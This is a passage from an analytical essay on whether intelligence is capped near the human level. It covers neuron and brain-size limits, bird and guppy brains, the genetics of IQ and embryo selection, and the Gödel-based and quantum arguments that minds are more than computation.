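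A deeper problem is that neither model measures intelligence in Russell's sense. Hofman uses the brain's capacity to process and integrate information as a stand-in, which he infers from volumes. Cochrane and colleagues use the number of memories compared per second, and they say explicitly that their definition leaves out whether the brain uses "smart algorithms" to choose its response.

That omission can make a large difference. Someone looking up a name in a directory of a million entries could check every entry, which takes up to a million comparisons. If the list is in alphabetical order, they could instead open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which takes about twenty. By Cochrane's measure, the first method would be more intelligent, because it compares more memories. The second gives the same answer with a fifty-thousandth of the work, on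 the same hardware. Russell's bounded optimality, by contrast, depends on the program that the hardware runs. To calculate a neuron ceiling on intelligence, we would have to know how close the brain's own program comes to the best one for neurons, and nobody knows that. Average IQ scores rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century with no biological change in the brain, as Werbos and Wack mention, which at least suggests that the same hardware could perform better than it had been.

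The limits also apply only to individual brains, so limits on axon width don't prevent animals from working together or people from storing information outside their heads. Fox points out that honeybees achieve more together than any of them could alone, and that people have long used writing to store what they can't hold in memory.

The trade-offs in these calculations apply to any thinking machine, but the numbers come from animal cells, and this distinction matters most for Russell's argument. Any such machine has to move signals over distances, keep them above the noise and get rid of heat, and Laughlin says that information, noise and energy are linked "at the thermodynamic level". The animal numbers in the models include a 2-millisecond synapse, fibres that conduct at 10 metres per second and pores that flicker at body temperature. If both the synapse and the fibre were a thousand times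 faster, the same equations would give a brain with the same wiring that responded a thousand times faster. So even if all these calculations are right, they set a limit only for neurons, and a limit near the human level for all matter would need a separate argument.

Cochrane and colleagues place *Homo sapiens* near the pinnacle of what is achievable "using current cellular carbon technology". In the same paper, they predict that silicon computers, which they say were already giving the world chess champion Garry Kasparov trouble, will keep improving exponentially for a considerable time.

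## Are human beings close to that ceiling?

Models by Cochrane and colleagues and by Hofman suggest that the human brain already has between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the processing power that neurons allow. Both models describe brain volumes, nerve fibres and signal delays, but neither explains why human brains stopped growing. If they stopped because neurons allowed little further improvement, people are near the neuron ceiling. But they may have stopped because a slightly better brain no longer led to more surviving children, and people could then be well below the ceiling.

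Fossil skulls can't show whether human beings are close to the ceiling. Neanderthals, who died out around 40,000 years ago, had brains at least as large as those of people today. The two kinds of human reached similar brain volumes after hundreds of thousands of years apart, which one would expect if brain growth had reached a hard limit, but also if larger brains had the same drawbacks for both. Both were large apes that walked upright, and both had to get an infant's head through a narrow pelvis and then feed the infant.

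### What a larger brain costs

An adult's brain uses a fifth of the body's energy. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), an essay on whether people can improve on evolution's work, puts a newborn's share at 60%. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70% of the body's resting energy, so a brain that used more would require either more food or a smaller organ somewhere else. Bats that hunt in open air, with few branches to dodge, have relatively small brains, presumably because a larger brain would not help them catch enough extra insects to supply the energy it used.

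Birth also constrains brain size. A wider pelvis would let a larger head through but would make walking less efficient. A baby's brain could instead grow more after birth, but a longer childhood gave hunger, disease and predators more time to kill the child before it could reproduce.

These disadvantages could explain why human brains stopped growing, but they don't show that a larger brain would think worse. Caesarean sections have already relaxed the limit on head size, and most people in rich countries could easily get the extra food a larger brain would need.

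Some researchers think food supply is not the only limit on the brain's energy. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* argues that the association cortex, which combines information from different senses and expanded greatly in human evolution, outgrew the oxygen that its blood vessels could deliver. In its account, this tissue makes up the difference by breaking down some glucose without oxygen. *Metabolic changes in schizophrenia and human brain evolution* suggests that the whole brain may run very close to its metabolic limit. Part of its reasoning is that brains grew within about two million years, which left little time for optimisation.

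That reasoning supports a limit on the current human brain, but it counts against a limit on what neurons can do. If evolution had too little time to improve the brain's energy supply, a better supply is probably possible. Cochrane and colleagues found that a far larger brain would have room for its blood vessels.

### Why more of one ability can make a mind worse

Some abilities have a best level, and going beyond it does harm. Persistence is a good example. Imagine a forager who picks a share 1 − e^(−*t*/10) of a bush's berries in *t* minutes and needs five minutes to walk to the next bush. The haul per minute is then

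(1 − e^(−*t*/10)) / (*t* + 5),

which is greatest when the forager moves on after about nine minutes. Someone who gives up after three minutes gathers 24% less, and someone who stays for twenty gathers 18% less. A drug that made people concentrate for longer would help the first forager and could easily hurt the second.

Real drugs seem to behave somewhat like this. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a drug for staying awake, improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher IQs. Farah and colleagues found in 2009 that amphetamine raised low scores and reduced high ones on a test of finding a word that links several others. Memory can also be too good. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory appeared to have no limit but who had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression.

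Abilities may also compete for the same resources. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of a resource, and each contributes the square root of the units it receives. An even split gives a total of 14.1. Moving 20 units from one ability to the other raises the second's contribution by 1.3 but lowers the first's by 1.6. Once selection has reached the best split, improving one ability by taking resources from the other makes the animal worse off overall. Someone trying to enhance the animal would miss this loss if they measured only the ability that improved.

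But this holds only while the total stays at 100 units. With 140 units, an even split gives 16.7, and both abilities improve. Such trade-offs are good evidence that evolution balanced the human mind sensibly with the resources available, but much weaker evidence that nobody could build a better mind from neurons with more resources. Drugs are also a crude test, because they change the chemistry of large parts of the brain at once. Turning up the voltage on a radio usually makes it worse, but that is very little evidence about whether better radios are possible.

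### Larger brains predict slightly higher scores

People with larger brains do only a little better on intelligence tests, which suggests that brain size isn't the main thing holding people back. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 194 samples with more than 26,000 people who had taken intelligence tests and had their brains scanned. The correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average (the usual measure of how widely people differ, equal to 15 points on an IQ test) should score about 3.6 points above average.

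Earlier estimates were higher. The first study to use magnetic resonance scans found a correlation of 0.51, and the first pooled analysis, in 2005, found 0.33. Results depend heavily on which studies researchers include and how they combine them, so Pietschnig and colleagues ran the analysis in many different ways. The most extreme choices gave 0.10 and 0.37, and three-quarters of the reasonable ones gave 0.26 or less. The team also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the published figures somewhat.

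Single large samples give similar correlations. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports that Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and intelligence among 13,608 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study, and that its own team had earlier found about 0.18. Both studies measured intelligence with one short reasoning test, which probably weakens the correlation. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 in a different Biobank sample of 18,426 people. It also notes that men have larger brains than women on average, yet their average scores differ very little or not at all, so something other than volume must make up the difference.

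So a brain of the present size can work considerably better or worse depending on how it is put together. Hofman's estimate relies on volumes, which makes it a poor guide to how close people are to the most intelligent brain that neurons could form. These studies don't rule out a benefit from doubling the brain, because the people in them differ in brain size by much less than that.

### Crows, parrots and guppies

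A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on tests of physical and social reasoning. Olkowicz and colleagues offered a likely explanation in 2016, when they counted the neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, which include crows and ravens. *Bird brains* recounts that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. Their neurons are smaller and closer together, perhaps because extra weight makes flying much harder.

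Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in brain regions useful for thinking than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* used the same counts to compare the pallium, the bird's equivalent of the cortex, with the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with about 0.26 in mammals.

The neuron ceiling applies to brains built like those of mammals, and birds suggest that evolution has found a better design. At twice the density, a human skull would hold over 170 billion neurons instead of about 86 billion. Denser packing works in crows, but nobody knows whether it would work in a brain as large as ours, because no bird has a brain remotely that large. Long fibres take up a larger share of a large brain than of a small one, and each extra neuron would need energy. Mammals never evolved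 such tightly packed neurons, probably because no mammal with a large brain had to fly.

Comparisons between species don't show what selection for a larger brain would do within one species. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues at Uppsala University tested this in guppies, using the design described in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*. They started with 75 pairs in each of three separate populations and let each pair produce at least two clutches of young before killing the parents to weigh their brains. They then calculated how much heavier or lighter each brain was than expected for the fish's length. In each population, they used the offspring of the most extreme pairs to found a large-brained line and a small-brained line.

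*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that guppy lines bred for larger and smaller brains differed by 9% in relative brain size after two generations. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that large-brained females outperformed small-brained ones in a learning task. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer young, which is an evolutionary trade-off. Wild guppies already carried the genes for a better brain, but they had presumably kept the smaller one because it left more energy for digestion and reproduction.

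Later results are more mixed. The paper by Kotrschal and colleagues is a reply to two biologists, Healy and Rowe, who doubted that brain size explained the better learning. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females from the seventh generation learned a task in which the correct choice kept switching. In males, *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that larger brains went with more developed sexual traits, the opposite of what a simple trade-off predicts.

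The guppies show that selection can stop well short of what a species' genes could build, but not that this happened in humans, because a guppy's brain is too small for any of the limits on large brains to have affected it.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on information at only about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

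People process information at a similar rate when the task doesn't involve their fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and in one record solve the competitor memorised the scrambled arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. Other tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 to 50, with reading and recognising objects at the top, so 10 is a rough figure.

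The eyes take in far more information than a person acts on. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain therefore discards all but about one part in a hundred million of this information before a person acts.

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, looked for a shortage of neurons that would explain this and did not find one. A realistic simulation of the simple decisions monkeys make in laboratories needs 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex alone has enough for 5,000 flies. Yet a person with two tasks has to wait before starting the second, and even chess grandmasters consider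 one line of play at a time.

Their best guess is that people think about one thing at a time because human thought inherited the design of the first nervous systems, which steered small sea creatures towards food. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so those creatures had no use for a brain that followed several routes at once. The design was good enough for our ancestors because their world changed slowly. If this is right, nothing forced evolution to revise it, and a brain made of the same neurons could in principle do much more.

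The figure is weak evidence for this. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes per second. It counts which key a typist presses, not how hard. It also doesn't measure the quality of a choice. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits by choosing one, whether the move is brilliant or a blunder. If the player thinks for ten minutes first, the rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second, roughly a thousandth of the typist's, but typing does not take a thousand times more intelligence.

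Our inability to pursue two trains of thought at once is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts bits. But the small circuits in the comparison each do one fixed job, while the part of the brain that chooses actions has to combine goals, memories and perceptions that can change at any moment. Running many copies of that part may be much harder than running many copies of a fly's small circuits. Zheng and Meister admit that nobody has identified the bottleneck, and until someone does, nobody can say how much we would gain by removing it.

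### Thousands of small differences

Intelligence test scores depend on thousands of gene variants, each with a tiny effect, and nobody has nearly all the favourable ones. The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that the right combination of existing variants could therefore produce people as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as he was beyond an ordinary person.

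Hsu writes a trait *y* as

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *g*ᵢ*g*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ + … + ε.

Here *g*ᵢ is the version of variant *i* a person has, and *x*ᵢ is that variant's own effect. The *z*ᵢⱼ terms cover cases where one variant changes another's effect, and ε is everything that isn't genetic. Hsu expects the first sum to account for most of the genetic differences between people. Relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and cattle breeders predict milk yields well by adding up the effects of individual variants.

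Hsu estimated the number of variants by comparing the genomes of several thousand people. Two people who differed by one standard deviation in ability seemed to differ at about 40 more places than two people of equal ability, which suggests roughly 10,000 variants. But he reports that the random noise was between 50 and 100 places, larger than the difference he was measuring. He treats the result as an upper bound, and adds that earlier searches for single genes had found so little that the true number must be large.

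The extrapolation follows from how random differences add up. If *N* variants each have a small effect, the standard deviation of the population is roughly the effect of √*N* of them. With 10,000 variants, one standard deviation is roughly the effect of 100 variants, so someone with all the favourable versions would be about 100 standard deviations above average, compared with the six that Hsu supposes for von Neumann.

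This shortcut overestimates the gain. It assumes that the good and bad versions of each variant are equally common, but Hsu's data suggest that the bad ones are usually rare. In his worked example, each bad version has a frequency of one in ten, so an average person has 1,000 of them and a standard deviation is about √1,000, or 32. Removing all 1,000 gains about 32 standard deviations, a third of the shortcut's estimate. That is still far beyond anyone who has lived. The chance of such a person being born is 0.9 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about one in 10⁴⁵⁸, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever been born.

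Breeders have changed other traits a great deal. In a maize experiment that has run for more than 100 generations, the strains selected for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and oil content is still rising in the high-oil strain. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. These cases show that a species' best existing member does not mark the limit of what its genes allow. Raising intelligence may be harder than raising oil content, however, because the parts of a brain have to work together.

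### What embryo selection could add

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can choose among embryos. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much intelligence this might add. The abstract of their paper appears in *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that a couple's embryos would vary in genetic potential with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, and that doctors could read this potential from the genome.

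In practice doctors would use a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many variants. The average gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is roughly

*e*ₙ × 15 × √(*R*² / 2).

Here *e*ₙ is how far the best of *n* random draws exceeds the average, in standard deviations, and *R*² is the share of differences in IQ that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because siblings differ less than strangers do. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to a score that predicts half of all differences in IQ, far more than any existing score predicts.

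*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a lower figure, a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, based on a simulation of 100,000 families. That gain implies a score that predicts about 14% of differences. The essay presents this result as confirming Karavani and colleagues' 2019 conclusion that such screening has limited utility. The last column below applies the same accuracy to other numbers of embryos.

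| Embryos to choose from | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points, Shulman and Bostrom | Gain in IQ points at the lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.6 |

Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. Also, 6 points is less than the average 8-point difference between one person's scores on tests taken a month apart. The formula assumes that a genetic score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers. For test scores, it usually predicts differences between siblings less well, because it partly reflects the home that parents with those genes provide.

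IVF patients typically have only about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. The writer Gwern Branwen modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Choosing one embryo out of ten, using the best polygenic score available in 2016, would have gained about 3 points before these losses. After the losses seen in two groups of real patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

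Parents can already screen embryos for predicted educational attainment, but little evidence supports the practice. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned against it. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic screening experimental and says that most of the data come from models and little from clinical outcomes. Branwen dates the first birth after such screening to mid-2020, so the oldest of these children is about six. It will be years before anyone can compare their adult abilities with the predictions.

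Larger gains would need repeated rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, laboratories would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, continuing for perhaps a dozen generations before implanting any. Nobody can yet do this with human cells. Branwen thinks it could raise a trait by many standard deviations, but says the effects of going that far are unclear.

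### Adding effects far beyond the data

Hsu argues that interactions between variants can be ignored because they hardly affect the differences between people. If two unfavourable versions each have a frequency of one in ten, only about one genome in a hundred has both. But this rarity also means that ordinary people provide little evidence about how particular combinations behave. A genome with all 10,000 favourable versions would differ from every genome ever studied. Adding up the variants' separate effects works well for comparing ordinary people, but it may give badly wrong predictions for such a genome.

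A small amount of curvature would be enough to make the additive prediction far too high. Suppose adding up genetic effects predicts a gain of *s* standard deviations above average, but the true gain is 10 × (1 − e^(−*s*/10)). At a predicted gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is 0.95, and at three it is 2.6. Researchers with noisy data might well miss the difference. At 32, the true gain is 9.6, less than a third of the prediction. The curve would not show up in IQ scores anyway, because testers set the scale by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve. A score of 32 standard deviations above average has no agreed meaning, since there is nobody to rank it against.

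There are biological reasons to expect the gains from favourable variants to flatten somewhat. Many of these variants may act in the same few ways, such as by making connections denser or improving the energy supply, and after enough of them another part of the brain becomes the bottleneck. Cochrane and colleagues made a similar point about improving axons without improving synapses. Selecting strongly for a high score can also damage traits that the score leaves out. Branwen reports that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with less disease, which is reassuring about modest changes, but this evidence comes from people within the normal range.

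Hsu's argument therefore makes it very likely that human genes could produce someone more intelligent than anyone who has lived, but it provides little evidence about how much more intelligent that person could be.

### If it is so good, why has evolution not made it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg, a philosopher and a neuroscientist then at Oxford, suggest testing any proposed enhancement by asking why evolution has not already produced it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. One possible example is a genetic change that Tang and colleagues made in 1999, which improved the memory of mice by giving them more of a receptor involved in learning. The change was simple, yet over a decade later nobody seemed to have found a wild population that had it.

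They allow three kinds of good answer. One is that conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. This could justify slightly longer brain growth in infancy, which would have killed children on the savannah through hunger or slow development but which well-fed children with doctors could survive. Sleeping less is harder to justify this way. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now, but it also does other things for the brain that researchers understand poorly.

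Natural selection favors traits that leave more surviving descendants, but an enhancement may also serve other goals, such as scientific discovery or invention. The psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists for a book published in 1952, and by Hsu's account their median scores were about four standard deviations above average. A long-running study of gifted children likewise found that those who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the top 1 in 100. More ability of this kind therefore seems to help with hard intellectual work even at very high levels.

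Finally, people may have tools that evolution lacked. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so it will essentially never assemble Hsu's ideal genome by chance, but someone who could write DNA might assemble it directly. Thinner axons fail the test on every ground, because they would still fire by accident even with more food or a different goal.

The genetics are hard to reconcile with the view that evolution made nothing better than the human brain because there is a universal limit near the human level. In Hsu's worked example, an average person carries about 1,000 variants that make the brain slightly worse, and someone as gifted as von Neumann would still carry about 800. If selection had pushed human brains to the limit of what matter can do, even the most gifted person alive should not have so many harmful variants.

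## Does intelligence depend on living tissue?

The limits on axon width, brain size and energy apply to neurons, so engineers could avoid them by building a thinking machine from other materials, unless only living tissue can think.

### Why the material should not matter

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of any other if the other machine's table is written on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite. The material of a universal machine affects its speed and size but not which functions it can compute. So if the brain's work is computation, silicon can do it too, an idea known as substrate independence.

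In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system perfectly. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes, but rejects, an argument that applies this to brains: the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws, so a universal quantum computer could simulate it as accurately as anyone liked. Given the same signals from the eyes and ears, the simulation would send the same commands to the muscles. Russell defines intelligence by the choice of actions, so the simulation would be as intelligent as the brain it copied.

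Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and something in the brain might violate it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers it very unlikely that any machine, however intelligent, could compute a function that no Turing machine can. It also points out that if intelligence seemed to have an "unphysical" ingredient, physicists would probably revise physics to include it, as they did when Newton's laws failed to account for the orbit of Mercury. Engineers could then try to use the new physics. Therefore, even if the brain did more than compute, that would not show that only living tissue could do so.

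The argument also leaves out how much computation simulating a brain would take. An ordinary computer may need 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* quantum particles that have two states each. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10²⁶. A quantum computer would need far fewer parts, but nobody could measure the starting state of a living brain in such detail. That detail would be unnecessary if thinking depends only on coarser things, such as which neurons fire and when. The amount of computation matters for Russell's definition because a simulation that ran too slowly to step out of the way of a car would not be very intelligent.

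A theorem about neural networks has a similar gap. Around 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. But as Landgrebe and Smith note, the proof shows only that a suitable network exists, and training might never find it.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

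The best-known argument that the brain does more than compute comes from mathematical logic. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. The rules are exact enough for a machine to check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

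He did this by constructing a sentence, G, that amounts to "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because proofs can be checked mechanically, and this would contradict G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds. As Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, presents it, the reasoning goes like this:

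1. Every machine is a concrete version of some formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are that system's theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't produce.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the person's mind is not that machine.

Someone could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas can then repeat the argument for each new machine.

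The standard reply is that step 3 is false when the machine is supposed to be one's own mind. People can see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine can't prove that it is consistent, but people seem no better able to prove that they are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

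Lucas answered that people do contradict themselves, but by mistake and not as a policy. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove any claim, whereas people don't accept every claim. This is a fair point about a machine that applies logic mechanically to all its claims. It is less convincing about a machine that never uses the contradiction, or one that drops a claim when it causes problems, as people do.

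Before Lucas wrote, Turing had already replied that the Gödel objection requires a machine that makes no mistakes, which "is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*). The same paper objects that a machine with built-in randomness still faces incompleteness. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends Gödel's theorem to reasoners that make errors and later withdraw them. These results show that fallible machines have blind spots, but they don't show that people lack them, as Lucas's argument requires.

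Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem in 1967. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires knowing the system's rules, and the rules of a human mind may be too complicated for anyone to work out. We could then be machines and never find our own Gödel sentences. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. Nobody has come close to writing down the procedures mathematicians use, but Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who revived Lucas's argument in two books, assumes they ought to be knowable, as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) explains.

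C. H. Whiteley's objection is the simplest. It uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Other people can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude from this that he is less intelligent than everyone else.

### Penrose's version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to repair the argument. Suppose some formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, must be sound too. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though F′ is supposed to capture everything I can work out. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures all of my mathematical reasoning.

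The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest step was "I know that my reasoning is sound", and argued that this belief leads to a contradiction of its own. Mathematicians' mistakes are another reason to doubt it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error 11 years later. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that only the truths they regard as "unassailable" count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague to save the argument. If an unassailable truth is one that will never need correcting, nobody can be sure which beliefs qualify.

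Logicians have mostly rejected both versions. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, concludes that Gödel's theorems alone don't imply that minds are more than machines. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) traces such arguments to misreadings of the theorem. In 1951, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems people can never solve. Lucas thought Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

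More recently, *Provability of Consistency* (2026) questions whether machines have the blind spot at all. It argues that Gödel's formula for consistency is stronger than what the mathematician David Hilbert originally meant by the word, and that the standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to verify a procedure that shows, for each derivation in turn, that it contains no contradiction. Anyone who thinks consistency means the single general statement will not accept this as a way round Gödel, but the older objections to Lucas are strong enough without it.

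Even if they all failed and Lucas was right, a machine that could never prove one contrived sentence about itself might still be better than any person at medicine, engineering and the rest of mathematics. Lucas wrote in 1990 that his argument does not show the mind to be uniformly better than a machine, "but only that it is one respect better and therefore different". To show that this difference limits intelligence in Russell's sense, someone would have to show that the missing ability matters for achieving objectives.

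### Quantum effects in neurons

Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate. An ordinary computer can simulate existing quantum mechanics, however slowly, so he proposed a change to the theory.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but when someone measures it they find only one. Penrose suggested that gravity causes this change, called collapse, and that no computation can reproduce the result. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it happens in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. *Quantum Models of Mind* outlines their model, in which microtubules carry out quantum computations that end in a collapse, and the collapse produces a moment of consciousness.

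A superposition lasts only until its surroundings disturb it, a process called decoherence. This happens quickly in a brain, which is warm and full of ions and water molecules. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes they are supposed to affect take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the longest-lived superposition would last about one ten-billionth as long as the fastest of these processes.

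Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had considered a pulse spread along a microtubule, while their model involves proteins in two shapes at once, which differ by a much smaller distance. Their corrected decoherence time was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested that ordered water and gels around the microtubules might protect the superpositions for longer. *Quantum Models of Mind* then reported a mistake in their reply concerning the temperature at which decoherence takes place.

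The reply shows that Tegmark's number depends heavily on the details of the model. But Hagan and colleagues still need the extra protection for coherence to last on the timescales of neurons. Their theory also requires the collapse to change how neurons fire in a way that classical chemistry could not. The vision scientist Stanley Klein noted that Penrose accepts that firing is classical and never explains what quantum effects would add at the synapse. The physicist Henry Stapp's quantum theory of mind avoids the dispute over decoherence. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), he accepts that decoherence is rapid and relies on quantum effects that quantum computers don't use.

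Penrose's argument from Gödel is the main reason to expect non-computable physics in the brain, so the proposal loses most of its support if that argument fails. If microtubules did use such physics, they would do so because of how their atoms are arranged, and a sufficiently skilled engineer might arrange other atoms to do the same. The resulting machine would not be a computer in Turing's sense, but Russell's argument doesn't require it to be one.

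### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith don't rely on new physics. They call themselves strict materialists and accept that a computer could reproduce a mind if someone had the right equations and starting conditions, but they argue that nobody can ever obtain these. A computer runs algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and in their view a human being is a complex system that mathematics can model only in part. They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare the best a machine could do to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather.

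Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds, a single player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95, and almost every player ends up with next to nothing. Machine learning relies on the assumption that later cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human life is not ergodic, this assumption always fails, and success on past data does not guarantee success on new data.

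However, a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Suppose a drawer holds one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads will be either 90% or 10%, while the average over both coins is 50%, so the process is not ergodic. Yet a simple program could identify the coin after a few tosses. A short program can also find that, in Peters's gamble, staking only a quarter of one's wealth each round makes it grow in the long run. Each round then multiplies the player's wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, which gives long-run growth of about 0.6% a round.

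Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. Real life is hard to learn because the future can differ from the past in ways nobody expected, which is a problem for people too. Landgrebe and Smith write that human brains nevertheless respond suitably to new situations without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But evolution produced those brains without a mathematical model of anything, and Arthur Samuel had no model of a good checkers player when his program learned to beat him. If trial and error could shape a material system that copes with novelty, it isn't clear why the same approach must fail with other materials.

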